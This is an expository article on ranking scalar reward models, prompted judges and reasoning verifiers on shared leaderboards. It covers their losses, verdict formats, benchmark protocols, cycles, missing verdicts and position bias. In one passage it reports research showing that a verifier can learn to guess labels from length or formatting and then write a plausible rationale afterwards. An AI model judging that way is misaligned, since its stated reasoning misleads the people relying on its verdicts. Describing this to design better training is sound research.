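# Ranking generative judges and scalar reward models on the same leaderboard

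## What is being ranked: scalar reward models, prompted judges and reasoning verifiers

A reward model leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems that judge language models' responses. Each system takes a prompt and one or more candidate responses, and returns a score or a choice. The organisers test the systems on examples where they know which response is better, and rank them by the share they get right.

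These leaderboards rank three kinds of evaluator. A *scalar reward model* reads a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, with no written reasoning. Much of the literature calls it discriminative. A *prompted judge* is a general language model that is instructed to compare or rate responses but hasn't been trained for that task. A *reasoning verifier* is a language model trained to write out its reasoning about a response before giving a verdict. Prompted judges and reasoning verifiers are both called *generative judges* because they generate their verdicts as text.

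### Why post-training needs an evaluator

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. At that stage it mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders and calendar trivia. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. One post-training method, instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers token by token. But tone, relevance and a sensible length are hard to write down as rules, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect such comparisons, fit an evaluator to them, and then train the language model, now called the *policy*,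 to produce responses that the evaluator scores highly.

Reward models get their name from reinforcement learning. The policy samples responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optization (PPO) makes the better-scored responses more likely. Evaluators are also used for *best-of-n selection*, in which the policy samples n responses to a prompt and the evaluator picks the one to keep, without changing any weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 candidates per prompt. Evaluators also grade finished models. In AlpacaFarm, for example, a language model takes the place of human raters, and a model's score is the share of prompts on which its response is preferred to a reference model's.

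These uses have slightly different requirements. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank single responses, as training does, while rank correlation may suit tasks that rank whole models. Training also depends on the gaps between scores, which their order doesn't show.

### Scalar reward models

Developers usually build a scalar reward model by attaching a small linear layer, the head, to an existing language model's internal representation of the last token. The model takes a prompt x followed by a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y), in one pass.

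The training data are pairs: for each prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons links the pairs to the scores. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). With each strength written as e raised to the score, this becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

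where y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the model's probability for the labelled preference is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70.

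The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss, so, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. Scores of 3 on a cooking question and 1 on a geometry proof therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better. Within one model and one prompt, the size of the gap is meaningful, and a gap of 1.5 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1. The distribution of scores also varies between models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) plotted the scores of many open reward models and found that only some followed a bell curve and only some centred on zero. A leaderboard can compare how these models order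 responses, but it cannot compare their scores directly because the scores have no common unit.

The single number also does not show which qualities of the response produced it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this opacity among the main weaknesses of the design.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no new head and no preference data. Its input is a piece of text that holds an instruction, the user's prompt and, in the common pairwise form, both responses. A short invented instruction might read:

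> Below are a question and two responses, A and B. Decide which response answers the question better. Explain your choice in one sentence, then write "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B".

The model then generates text as it would for any other request, perhaps "Response A gives the correct date and Response B does not. Verdict: A". A small program extracts the final letter. Alternatively, the evaluator can skip the explanation and read the probability that the model gives to the token "A". The instruction can also ask the model to rate a single response. These protocols can produce different results from the same model.

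A prompted judge's standards come from its general training and the wording of its instructions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *RM-R1* that general models may struggle to judge consistently without training for the task. Their comparison suggests this handicap is modest for a strong model. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, averaged 77.7 per cent over three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar reward model in the paper's table.

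### Reasoning verifiers

A reasoning verifier usually takes the same input as a pairwise prompted judge, but the two differ in training and generally in output length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the format as a critique followed by an outcome. The model first analyses the two responses, sometimes listing criteria and weights, and then names the winner.

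RM-R1 is a clear example of the training, which has two stages. The starting point is an ordinary instruction-following model.

1. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a labelled pair and writes a reasoning trace that justifies the label. The smaller model learns to reproduce the trace and the label after it, token by token. About 8,700 examples were enough for this stage.
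2. The model then writes judgments of its own on labelled pairs and receives a reward of +1 when its final verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded judgments more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues added the second stage because models that only imitate tend to overfit to patterns in the traces. They also instructed the model to classify each task before judging it. On a mathematics or coding task, the model solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution; on a chat task, it first writes a rubric. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 per cent over the three benchmarks, ahead of every scalar model in the comparison. On RewardBench alone, however, the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored higher, 95.1 to 90.9, so which kind of evaluator ranks first depends on the test set.

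A reward that checks only the verdict leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that a verifier can then learn to predict labels from length or formatting and write a plausible rationale afterwards. For the imitation stage, they had a model write reasoning traces without seeing the labels, discarded any trace that reached the wrong verdict, and kept 50,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, they had the verifier judge each remaining pair eight times and drew 5,000 comparisons from those it got right between two and six times, which excluded pairs that were too easy or too hard. The reward multiplies correctness by a score for how well the differences and criteria named by the verifier match reference evidence, so a wrong verdict receives nothing and a correct verdict reached on the wrong grounds receives little.

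Some leaderboard entries fit none of these descriptions exactly. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on preference labels to output the letter A or B without reasoning first. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) mentions a variant that asks a model whether one response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This second design behaves like a scalar model in use, although its score is a language model's token probability.

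### Pairwise accuracy

All these systems can be ranked by *pairwise accuracy*. Each test item is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better and the other worse, and pairwise accuracy is the share of items in which the evaluator prefers the response labelled better. A scalar model prefers the response it scores higher, and a pairwise judge prefers the one it names in its verdict. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Malik and colleagues later switched to one correct response among four for most of their benchmark, which lowers the guessing rate to 25 per cent.

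In an invented example, the prompt gives a train's departure time as 14:50 and its arrival time as 17:05, and the task is to work out how long the journey lasts. Response A, which is labelled as the better one, is just "2 hours 15 minutes". In Response B, the time from 14:50 to 16:50 is correctly given as two hours, but the remaining time to 17:05 is given as "another 25 minutes", for a total of 2 hours 25 minutes.

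| Evaluator | Input | Output | Prefers | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and A; then, separately, prompt and B | 1.9 for A, 1.7 for B | A | 1 |
| Prompted judge | Instruction, prompt, A and B | "B shows its working clearly. Verdict: B" | B | 0 |
| Reasoning verifier | Instruction, prompt, A and B | Works out 2 hours 15 minutes, finds the slip in B, "Verdict: A" | A | 1 |

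The scalar model and the verifier each receive one point here, although the verifier found the error and the scalar model barely favoured A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scalar model's gap of 0.2 gives A only a 55 per cent chance of being the better response. A gap of 5 would also have received one point.

### One response or two

In the table above, the scalar model scored A and B separately, and a line of code then compared the scores. Both judges read the two responses in a single text. This difference causes most of the difficulties of a mixed ranking.

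It does not come from the training objective. Wang and colleagues show that a judge trained to output one letter can have nearly the same loss as a scalar model. Write Z_A and Z_B for the raw scores that the network gives to the two letters before turning them into probabilities. With a technique called label smoothing, which assigns a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong letter, the loss for a pair whose correct letter is A is

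$$-\log \sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \varepsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B).$$

The left-hand term is the Bradley-Terry loss. But Z_A and Z_B depend on the whole text, including both responses and their order, whereas r(x, y) depends on only one response.

Seeing both responses can help because, as Chen, Huang and colleagues point out, a preference may depend on a few details that differ between them, and general criteria written from the prompt alone can miss those details. There is some evidence that the pairwise design also generalizes better to new data. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative model on the same preference data. The scalar model did better on held-out pairs from that source, and the generative model did better on RewardBench, a result they call preliminary.

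Scoring each response separately has advantages. Swapping the order of A and B can change a pairwise judge's preference but not a scalar model's. A pairwise judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot happen with scalar scores. For best-of-n selection with 16 candidates, a scalar model computes 16 scores, while a judge that compares every pair makes 120 comparisons. A pairwise verdict also doesn't provide a score for a single response, so to get one, Wang and colleagues have to generate a reference response and measure how strongly the model prefers the new response to it.

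### How the three kinds came to share a table

The first leaderboard did not have to deal with this asymmetry on any scale. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), which the Allen Institute for AI launched on 20 March of that year, covered just over 30 models of two types. Some were scalar models trained as classifiers. The others came from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a policy contains an implicit reward,

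$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the model before DPO training, and β is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO models therefore also produced one number per response, and three of the top five places at launch went to them.

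The first version of Lambert and colleagues' paper left out generative models because they often needed a separate prompt for each model and more computation per example. Ai2 soon added a script for generative models to the project's code, and a revised version of the paper included prompted judges in the main table. The scalar model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B ranked first with 89.0, just ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 88.1. However, ArmoRM's average included a section of older test sets, at half weight, for which Gemini had no result. On the four sections that both models had results for, ArmoRM averaged 90.8, which widens its lead from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

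Tables that mix different types of model then became the normal format. In 2025, Malik and colleagues ranked a scalar model with 8 billion parameters first, with a score of 84.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth, with 79.5. They prompted each generative model in two ways and reported the better result. By then, reasoning verifiers had their own block of rows in the RM-R1 comparison. The 2026 RIGHTDIFF paper still lists prompted judges, scalar models and generative reward models together, although the prompted judges all date from 2024.

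Suppose a scalar model, a prompted judge and a reasoning verifier each reach 80 per cent accuracy on the same leaderboard. The scalar model scored each response separately, while the other two compared responses directly and chose between them, following instructions that someone had to write. What does a single accuracy number mean when it covers all three?

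## Getting a comparable verdict from each kind of model

A scalar reward model gives each response in a pair a number, and the leaderboard can compare the two directly. A generative judge produces text, so the organisers must decide what to ask it and how to turn its reply into a preference. These choices can greatly change the accuracy measured for the same model. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the same responses in four ways. Its pairwise accuracy was 43.8 per cent when it rated each response from 1 to 10 and 58.2 per cent when it ranked four responses together. It reached 61.3 per cent when the score came from the probability the model gave to the response's own words, and 66.8 per cent when the score was the probability of answering "YES" to a question about whether the response was good.

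### Six verdict formats

Suppose the train question from the previous section (departure 14:50, arrival 17:05) has four responses. A gives the correct 2 hours 15 minutes, B gives 2 hours 25, C gives 3 hours 15 and D gives 1 hour 55.

A scalar model reads the question with one response at a time and returns a score for each, say, 1.9 for A, 1.7 for B, 0.4 for C and −0.3 for D. These scores determine every pairwise preference, the best response and a complete ranking, although the model never compares A with B directly. DPO policies can supply scores in the same way.

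In a forced choice, the evaluator reads the question with two responses and picks the better one. Prompted judges can do this, and most reasoning verifiers train on this format. The answer does not show how strong the preference is, and the judge cannot call the responses equal. The answer may also depend on which response came first. A scalar model cannot take two responses in one input, but comparing its scores for the two responses gives the same kind of answer.

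Some developers have the judge score both responses as well as choose between them, to keep the margin by which one beats the other. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge that reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then must rank one above the other. The scores and the ranking can contradict each other, so the training reward includes a small penalty when they do.

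To choose the best of four responses, a generative judge reads them all in one prompt. This takes one call, whereas comparing the same four in pairs would take six. If the judge names only the best, the order of the other three is lost. The organisers can ask for a complete ranking instead, but that is harder, and some models cannot do it. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked four responses at a time in Zhou and Li's test, its pairwise accuracy was 50.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. A scalar model makes the same choice by taking the response it scores highest.

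A judge can rate responses from 1 to 10 in separate calls, so that it sees one response at a time, as a scalar model does. However, these ratings are coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several of the four candidates the same rating, and two responses that both receive a 7 can't be ranked against each other. Any judge that follows instructions can produce ratings, although a verifier trained only on pairs hasn't been trained to do so.

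The fifth format uses the probability of a verdict token. Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each letter. If these are 0.52 for A and 0.44 for B, dividing 0.52 by their sum gives A a preference of 0.54, which preserves the margin that is lost when only the letter is recorded. The pointwise version scores a single response by the probability of "YES". Both versions require access to the probabilities, which rules out models behind an interface that returns only text. Reading the probabilities immediately also skips the judge's reasoning, but reading them after the reasoning may recover little of the margin, because once the judge has declared A the winner, almost no probability is left for B.

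The expected rating applies the same idea to a scale. If p_k is the probability that the judge gives to the rating k, the score is

$$\bar{k} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k .$$

Suppose the judge gives A probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the ratings 6, 7 and 8, and gives B 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so the written ratings would probably tie, but the expected ratings are 7.2 and 6.8. Using the expected rating gives a prompted judge an output close to a scalar model's. This method requires the same access as the other token method, but it can also misread ratings of 10. Some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so a program that looks only at the first token cannot distinguish a 1 from a 10.

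The wording of a judge's instructions matters even when the format stays the same. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran three prompted judges on the same pairs of correct and incorrect responses, each with two sets of instructions, labelled ArenaHard and Alpaca.

| Judge | ArenaHard instructions | Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
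| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Claude 3.5 would rank second or thirteenth among the 16 entries, depending on which of two sets of instructions it was given. Its accuracy differed most in mathematics, where it was 0.86 with one set and 0.63 with the other. On the coding pairs, its accuracy was close to chance with both.

### The protocols of five benchmarks

The main benchmarks differ in how many responses they include per prompt, where their labels come from and what a judge has to do.

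| Benchmark | Test item | Origin of the labels | Scalar model | Generative judge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, two responses each | Existing test sets, checked by people | Two separate scores | Usually names the better of two | 50% |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompts, with responses that vary in style and length | Correctness | Two separate scores | Names the better of two | 50% |
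| RMB | Prompts from 49 real-world scenarios, with pairs and longer lists | A language model's judgments | Preferred response must beat every alternative | Same requirement | 50% on pairs, lower on lists |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | 16,038 pairs | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | Two separate scores | Names the better of two | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness part | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Automatic checks | 32 separate scores | Names the better of two, on five sampled pairs per prompt | 50% on pairs |
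| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly four responses each | Varies by domain | Separate scores | Picks the best of four, or rates each | 25% |

The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, measures how the quality of the selected response changes as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. A scalar model needs 32 scores per prompt for this, but judges cannot easily compare 32 responses at once. Frick and colleagues therefore drew five pairs from each prompt's responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and ran scalar models on the same pairs. This makes pairwise accuracy comparable between judges and scalar models, but only scalar models have curves for larger selections.

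The test items can also favour one kind of evaluator. In RewardBench's Chat Hard section, 319 of the 456 prompts come from adversarial subsets of LLMBar, a test set that Lambert and colleagues describe as designed to fool language models acting as judges. RMB could instead favour prompted judges, because its labels come from a language model's judgments and a judge with similar biases could agree with them even when they are wrong.

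Raj and colleagues report 90.8 for their judge on RM-Bench, but warn that pairwise scores on this benchmark are not directly comparable with scalar ones. Their judge's largest lead over a bigger generative model was on the hard items, where the worse response looks better. Seeing both responses may help most on these items, because the judge can weigh the style of one against the substance of the other.

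### RewardBench 2 in detail

Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are real user prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used, and the responses come from 20 models or from people.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates the correct response from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
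| Math | 183 | Its answer is right |
| Safety | 450 | In most cases it declines a harmful request that the others fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, and each should beat every incorrect one |

In the first five domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the evaluator gets the point only if it puts the correct one first. Guessing scores 25 per cent, which leaves more room between chance and a good score than on pairs, but the test is also harder. If a model ranked the correct response above each incorrect one 90 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would put the correct response first on 0.9³ = 73 per cent of prompts. Real errors cluster, however, so the actual score can be quite different. RMGAP also has four responses per prompt, and the best scalar model tested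 on it had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0 per cent. With independent errors, that model would have chosen the best of four on 34 per cent of prompts, but it did so on 49.2 per cent. A pairwise score therefore cannot be converted into a four-way score by formula.

Each domain is designed to limit differences between responses other than the one being tested. In precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that a well-written response that breaks the constraint is not compared with a poor one that obeys it. For Focus, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly, and the incorrect responses answer the rewritten version. For example, the incorrect responses to a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 discuss its environmental effects.

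The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a correct answer in a small domain raises it more than one in a large domain. A prompt in precise instruction following carries about three times the weight of a prompt in Focus.

Malik and colleagues tried two strategies for generative models. In the ranking strategy, the judge reads all four responses and names the best. In the rating strategy, it scores each response alone from 1 to 10, and it gets partial credit if the correct response ties for first. The paper reports the better result for each model. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, ranking is the default, but the code always uses ratings for the Ties domain, where a prompt can have more than 20 responses. The average for a judge listed under the ranking strategy therefore combines choices from five domains with ratings from one,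 while another judge on the leaderboard may have used ratings in all six.

The Factuality domain incidentally tests how stable a judge's choices are. To check the labels, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four responses and discarded the roughly 30 per cent of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. Claude had therefore picked the labelled response at least once on every remaining item, yet it scored 73.3 on Factuality when it later appeared on the leaderboard. Different instructions, random variation between runs or the rating strategy could each have contributed to the drop.

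### What the better of two tries is worth

Reporting the better of two results raises the expected score even when neither strategy is better than the other. Suppose both have the same true accuracy μ, and the measured results X₁ and X₂ differ from it only by independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average distance between two such results is 2s/√π, so

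$$E[\max(X_1,X_2)] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}E|X_1-X_2| = \mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,s .$$

For example, a judge might have a true accuracy of 80 per cent in each of RewardBench 2's first five domains under both strategies. Ties is excluded because the code uses ratings there under either strategy. With the domain sizes above, the five domains contribute a standard error of about 0.9 points to the overall average, and taking the better of two tries raises the expected score by about 0.5 points.

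This is an upper estimate because it assumes the errors are independent. Both strategies use the same prompts, and a judge that gets a question wrong in one format will often get it wrong in the other. If the errors have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine different models on a language inference task. At that value the gain is 0.44 standard errors, or 0.4 points in the example. Errors may well be more correlated between two prompts given to a single model than between two models from different companies.

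A difference of half a point can reorder models with close scores on a leaderboard, but it cannot explain a five-point gap. The larger gains come from strategies that actually differ in quality. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a prompted judge with 235 billion parameters, had a pairwise accuracy of 69.8 per cent in RMGAP when it ranked four responses and 58.1 per cent when it rated them separately. Choosing the better strategy is reasonable there, since anyone using the judge would do the same, but choosing it on the test items is a problem. An organiser can avoid this by picking the strategy on a separate set of prompts and then running the test once.

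A scalar model's output can be read in only one way, but its developers can still select among models. Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar models and tabulated the best one for each combination of base model and training data, across settings and random seeds, so their own entries also benefited from selection. A scalar model's score can also vary between runs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that scored 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 in different runs of the same tool, and traces such variation to the way model code handles batches and cuts off long inputs. That range is wider than the expected benefit of trying a second prompt.

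### What isolated pairs cannot show

A pairwise judge can produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while a scalar model's scores always put responses in a consistent order. Pairwise accuracy does not capture this difference. A benchmark of isolated pairs has only two responses per prompt, and a cycle only appears when the judge compares all three pairs from the same three responses.

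Even then, accuracy alone would not reveal a cycle. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C. A scalar model that ranks them A, C, B gets two of the three pairs right, an accuracy of 67 per cent. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has the same accuracy, but only the scalar model ranks one response above both others. To detect cycles, the organisers have to group the verdicts by prompt and count the triples that have no consistent order.

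Cycles could be common. If a judge gets each pair right with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that a triple is cyclic is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). That is 16 per cent of triples at 80 per cent accuracy and 9 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. Real judges probably make related errors on related pairs, so these figures only illustrate the possible scale. Cycles do no harm to a user who needs only isolated comparisons, but in best-of-n selection the winner can depend on which comparisons the program makes first.

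Asking for a complete ranking prevents cycles within a single reply, but the ranking can change from one call to the next. Zhou and Li measured a form of this instability. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in different styles, then wrote four prompts, each suited to one of the responses. For a task about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits a user drafting legal documents, and a chatty explanation suits one preparing a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and an evaluator is consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings.

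| Evaluator in RMGAP | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, ranking four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The best scalar model and the best ranking judge are practically tied on both measures of accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranked models only by accuracy would show them as equals, even though the scalar model is more than three times as consistent.

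The size of the gap needs careful interpretation, however. Each prompt has one suitable response, and accuracy depends only on how that response compares with the other three. Consistency also requires the other three to stay in the same order, although the benchmark has no correct order for them. A judge that always put the suitable response first and ranked the rest at random would have perfect accuracy but a consistency of 1 in 36, or 2.8 per cent. Zhou and Li also shuffled the responses before each ranking to reduce position bias. If the shuffle differed between paraphrases, some of the inconsistency comes from the order of presentation rather than the wording. A scalar model scores each response separately, so shuffling cannot affect it.

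An evaluator can be highly consistent without being accurate. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses the same way would be 100 per cent consistent but only 50 per cent accurate, because each response is the right answer to one of the four prompts. The two DPO policies in the test come fairly close to this pattern, with consistency of 56 and 59 per cent and pairwise accuracy of about 55 per cent. Consistency is useful for comparing evaluators of similar accuracy, such as those in the first two rows of the table.

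### Verdicts that never arrive

A scalar model returns a number for every input it can read, but a judge can reach its output limit before giving a verdict, answer in the wrong format or refuse. Raj and colleagues found that their judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, another pairwise test, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 per cent when they limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because some outputs ended before the verdict. If unfinished items counted as errors and were no harder than the rest, they would account for the whole drop by making up about 5 per cent of the test.

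The score depends partly on how missing verdicts are counted. If a verifier returns a readable verdict on 950 of 1,000 pairs and gets 836 of them right, its accuracy is 88% when missing verdicts are excluded and 83.6% when they count as wrong.

| Rule for the 50 missing verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88.0% |
| Assign one of the two responses at random | 86.1% on average |
| Count them as errors | 83.6% |

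Leaving out missing verdicts gives the highest score and can overstate the accuracy of a verifier that runs out of space mainly on hard items. Assigning verdicts at random is harmless when failures are rare. Kohli did this for fewer than 0.1 per cent of judgments, and 21 of the 28 failures came from one model. Zhou and Li tried up to three times to read a rating and entered a 5 if every attempt failed. This can create a tie with a genuine 5, and their accuracy measure counts ties as errors. For ranking evaluators in use, counting missing verdicts as errors is the most defensible rule, because a training run or a selection program would also have to do without them. The share of missing verdicts and the output limit should be reported with the score.

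Developers can train a judge to produce fewer unreadable verdicts. Raj and colleagues gave their judge a reward of −8 for an unreadable verdict and at least −6 for a readable one, so even a badly wrong verdict scored better than an unreadable one. A prompted judge has had no such training in the format the organisers chose.

Refusals are harder to interpret because they may not come from the model. Malik and colleagues note that commercial providers' safety filters may have blocked some of the requests in their Safety domain. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of the 450 prompts, and the judge would have got 18 of them right. Counting all 20 as errors lowers the Safety score by 4 points and the overall average by 0.7, though the judge never received the responses. Reporting the number of blocked requests separately would let readers distinguish the judge's errors from the provider's filtering.

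### A shared protocol or each model's own format

A shared protocol is meant to ensure that differences in score come from the evaluators rather than the questions put to them. If one judge chooses among four responses and another rates them one by one, a ten-point gap between their scores may be weak evidence of a difference between the models, because Qwen3-235B-A22B's own score changes by more than that between the two formats. A shared protocol also limits the number of tries and makes results from different months easier to compare.

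But a shared format affects the two kinds of model differently. In pairwise comparison, judges get both responses at once, while scalar models get only one. Rating each response separately gives both kinds of model the same information, but it is an unfamiliar task for a judge trained on pairs, and it rounds the judge's output to one of ten values. The argument for native formats is that people will use each evaluator as its developers intended, so a leaderboard that forbids this measures a setup nobody will use. The RewardBench documentation partly supports this approach by inviting developers to contribute a custom prompt for their model.

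The two positions concern different questions, and a leaderboard can accommodate both by reporting two scores for each judge. The first would come from a common pairwise prompt on the same pairs that the scalar models score, and the second from the judge's native format, with the prompt fixed in advance on separate data. A third score, from rating responses separately, would help users who need a value for each response. Suppose a verifier reaches 84 per cent on pairs and 76 per cent when it rates responses alone, and a scalar model reaches 80. The verifier is then the better choice for comparing two finished drafts, but the scalar model is better for scoring responses one at a time. In a table with only the pairwise column, the verifier would look better for both uses.

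## Controlling and scoring position bias

When a judge compares two responses in one prompt, it may prefer one because of where it appears, a tendency called *position bias*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of prompted judges, found strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first response. Leaderboard organisers have to decide how to measure this bias and whether to deduct points for it, and their decision can determine whether a judge or a scalar model ranks first.

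### Swapping the order

To detect position bias, the organisers run each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. If the judge prefers response A when A comes first and response B when B comes first, its preferred response has *flipped*. The program must translate positions back into responses before comparing the verdicts, because "the first response is better" means A in one run and B in the other. Otherwise, it would count flips as agreement and vice versa.

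A scalar model cannot flip because it scores each response separately, so there is no order to exchange.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred response changes. Some studies instead report a net bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first position departs from one half. Suppose a judge that never declares a tie picks the first position in both runs on a share f₁ of the pairs and the second position in both runs on a share f₂. Then

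$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2, \qquad \text{net bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_1 - f_2).$$

A low net position bias does not guarantee stable verdicts. A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the responses on 20 per cent of pairs has a net bias of zero if it favours the first position in half of those pairs and the second position in the other half.

### How much the bias varies

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured the net bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, so neither a recent release nor a well-known developer guarantees low bias. By the formula above, a judge with a net bias of 0.192 and no ties would flip on at least 38 per cent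 of pairs. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and those models might behave differently with it on.

Flip rates from other tests are often high. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3 per cent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 76.2 per cent for Llama3-8B. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of the pairs, so Llama3-8B's rate suggests that position often mattered more than content. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising. Their average flip rate was 31.4 per cent, and the best judge's was 24.4 per cent. These figures include ties that became preferences after the swap.

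The direction of the bias also differs between models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that GPT-4 tended to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three newer judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of these and the first position both times in only one. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of just 0.041 for the same model, so a bias measured on one task may not predict the bias on another.

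The judge's instructions also affect position bias. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B 350 pairs in both orders. When the prompt asked only for the preferred response, the model chose the first one in 624 of 700 calls. A longer prompt, which asked for a reference answer first and allowed ties, produced 618 ties. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 compare answers to questions about images. With a fixed prompt, it preferred the same answer in both orders on 80.1 per cent of pairs. Instructions written for each pair lowered this to 72.7 per cent but raised accuracy on a single random order from 62.9 to 66.1 per cent, so an organiser who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the prompt that made the judge more sensitive to order.

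Close pairs are more vulnerable, and a small model of the judge explains why. Let d be the judge's preference for A on content, measured in log-odds, and b the pull of the first position. Then the log-odds that the judge chooses A are

$$d + b \ \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when B comes first}.$$

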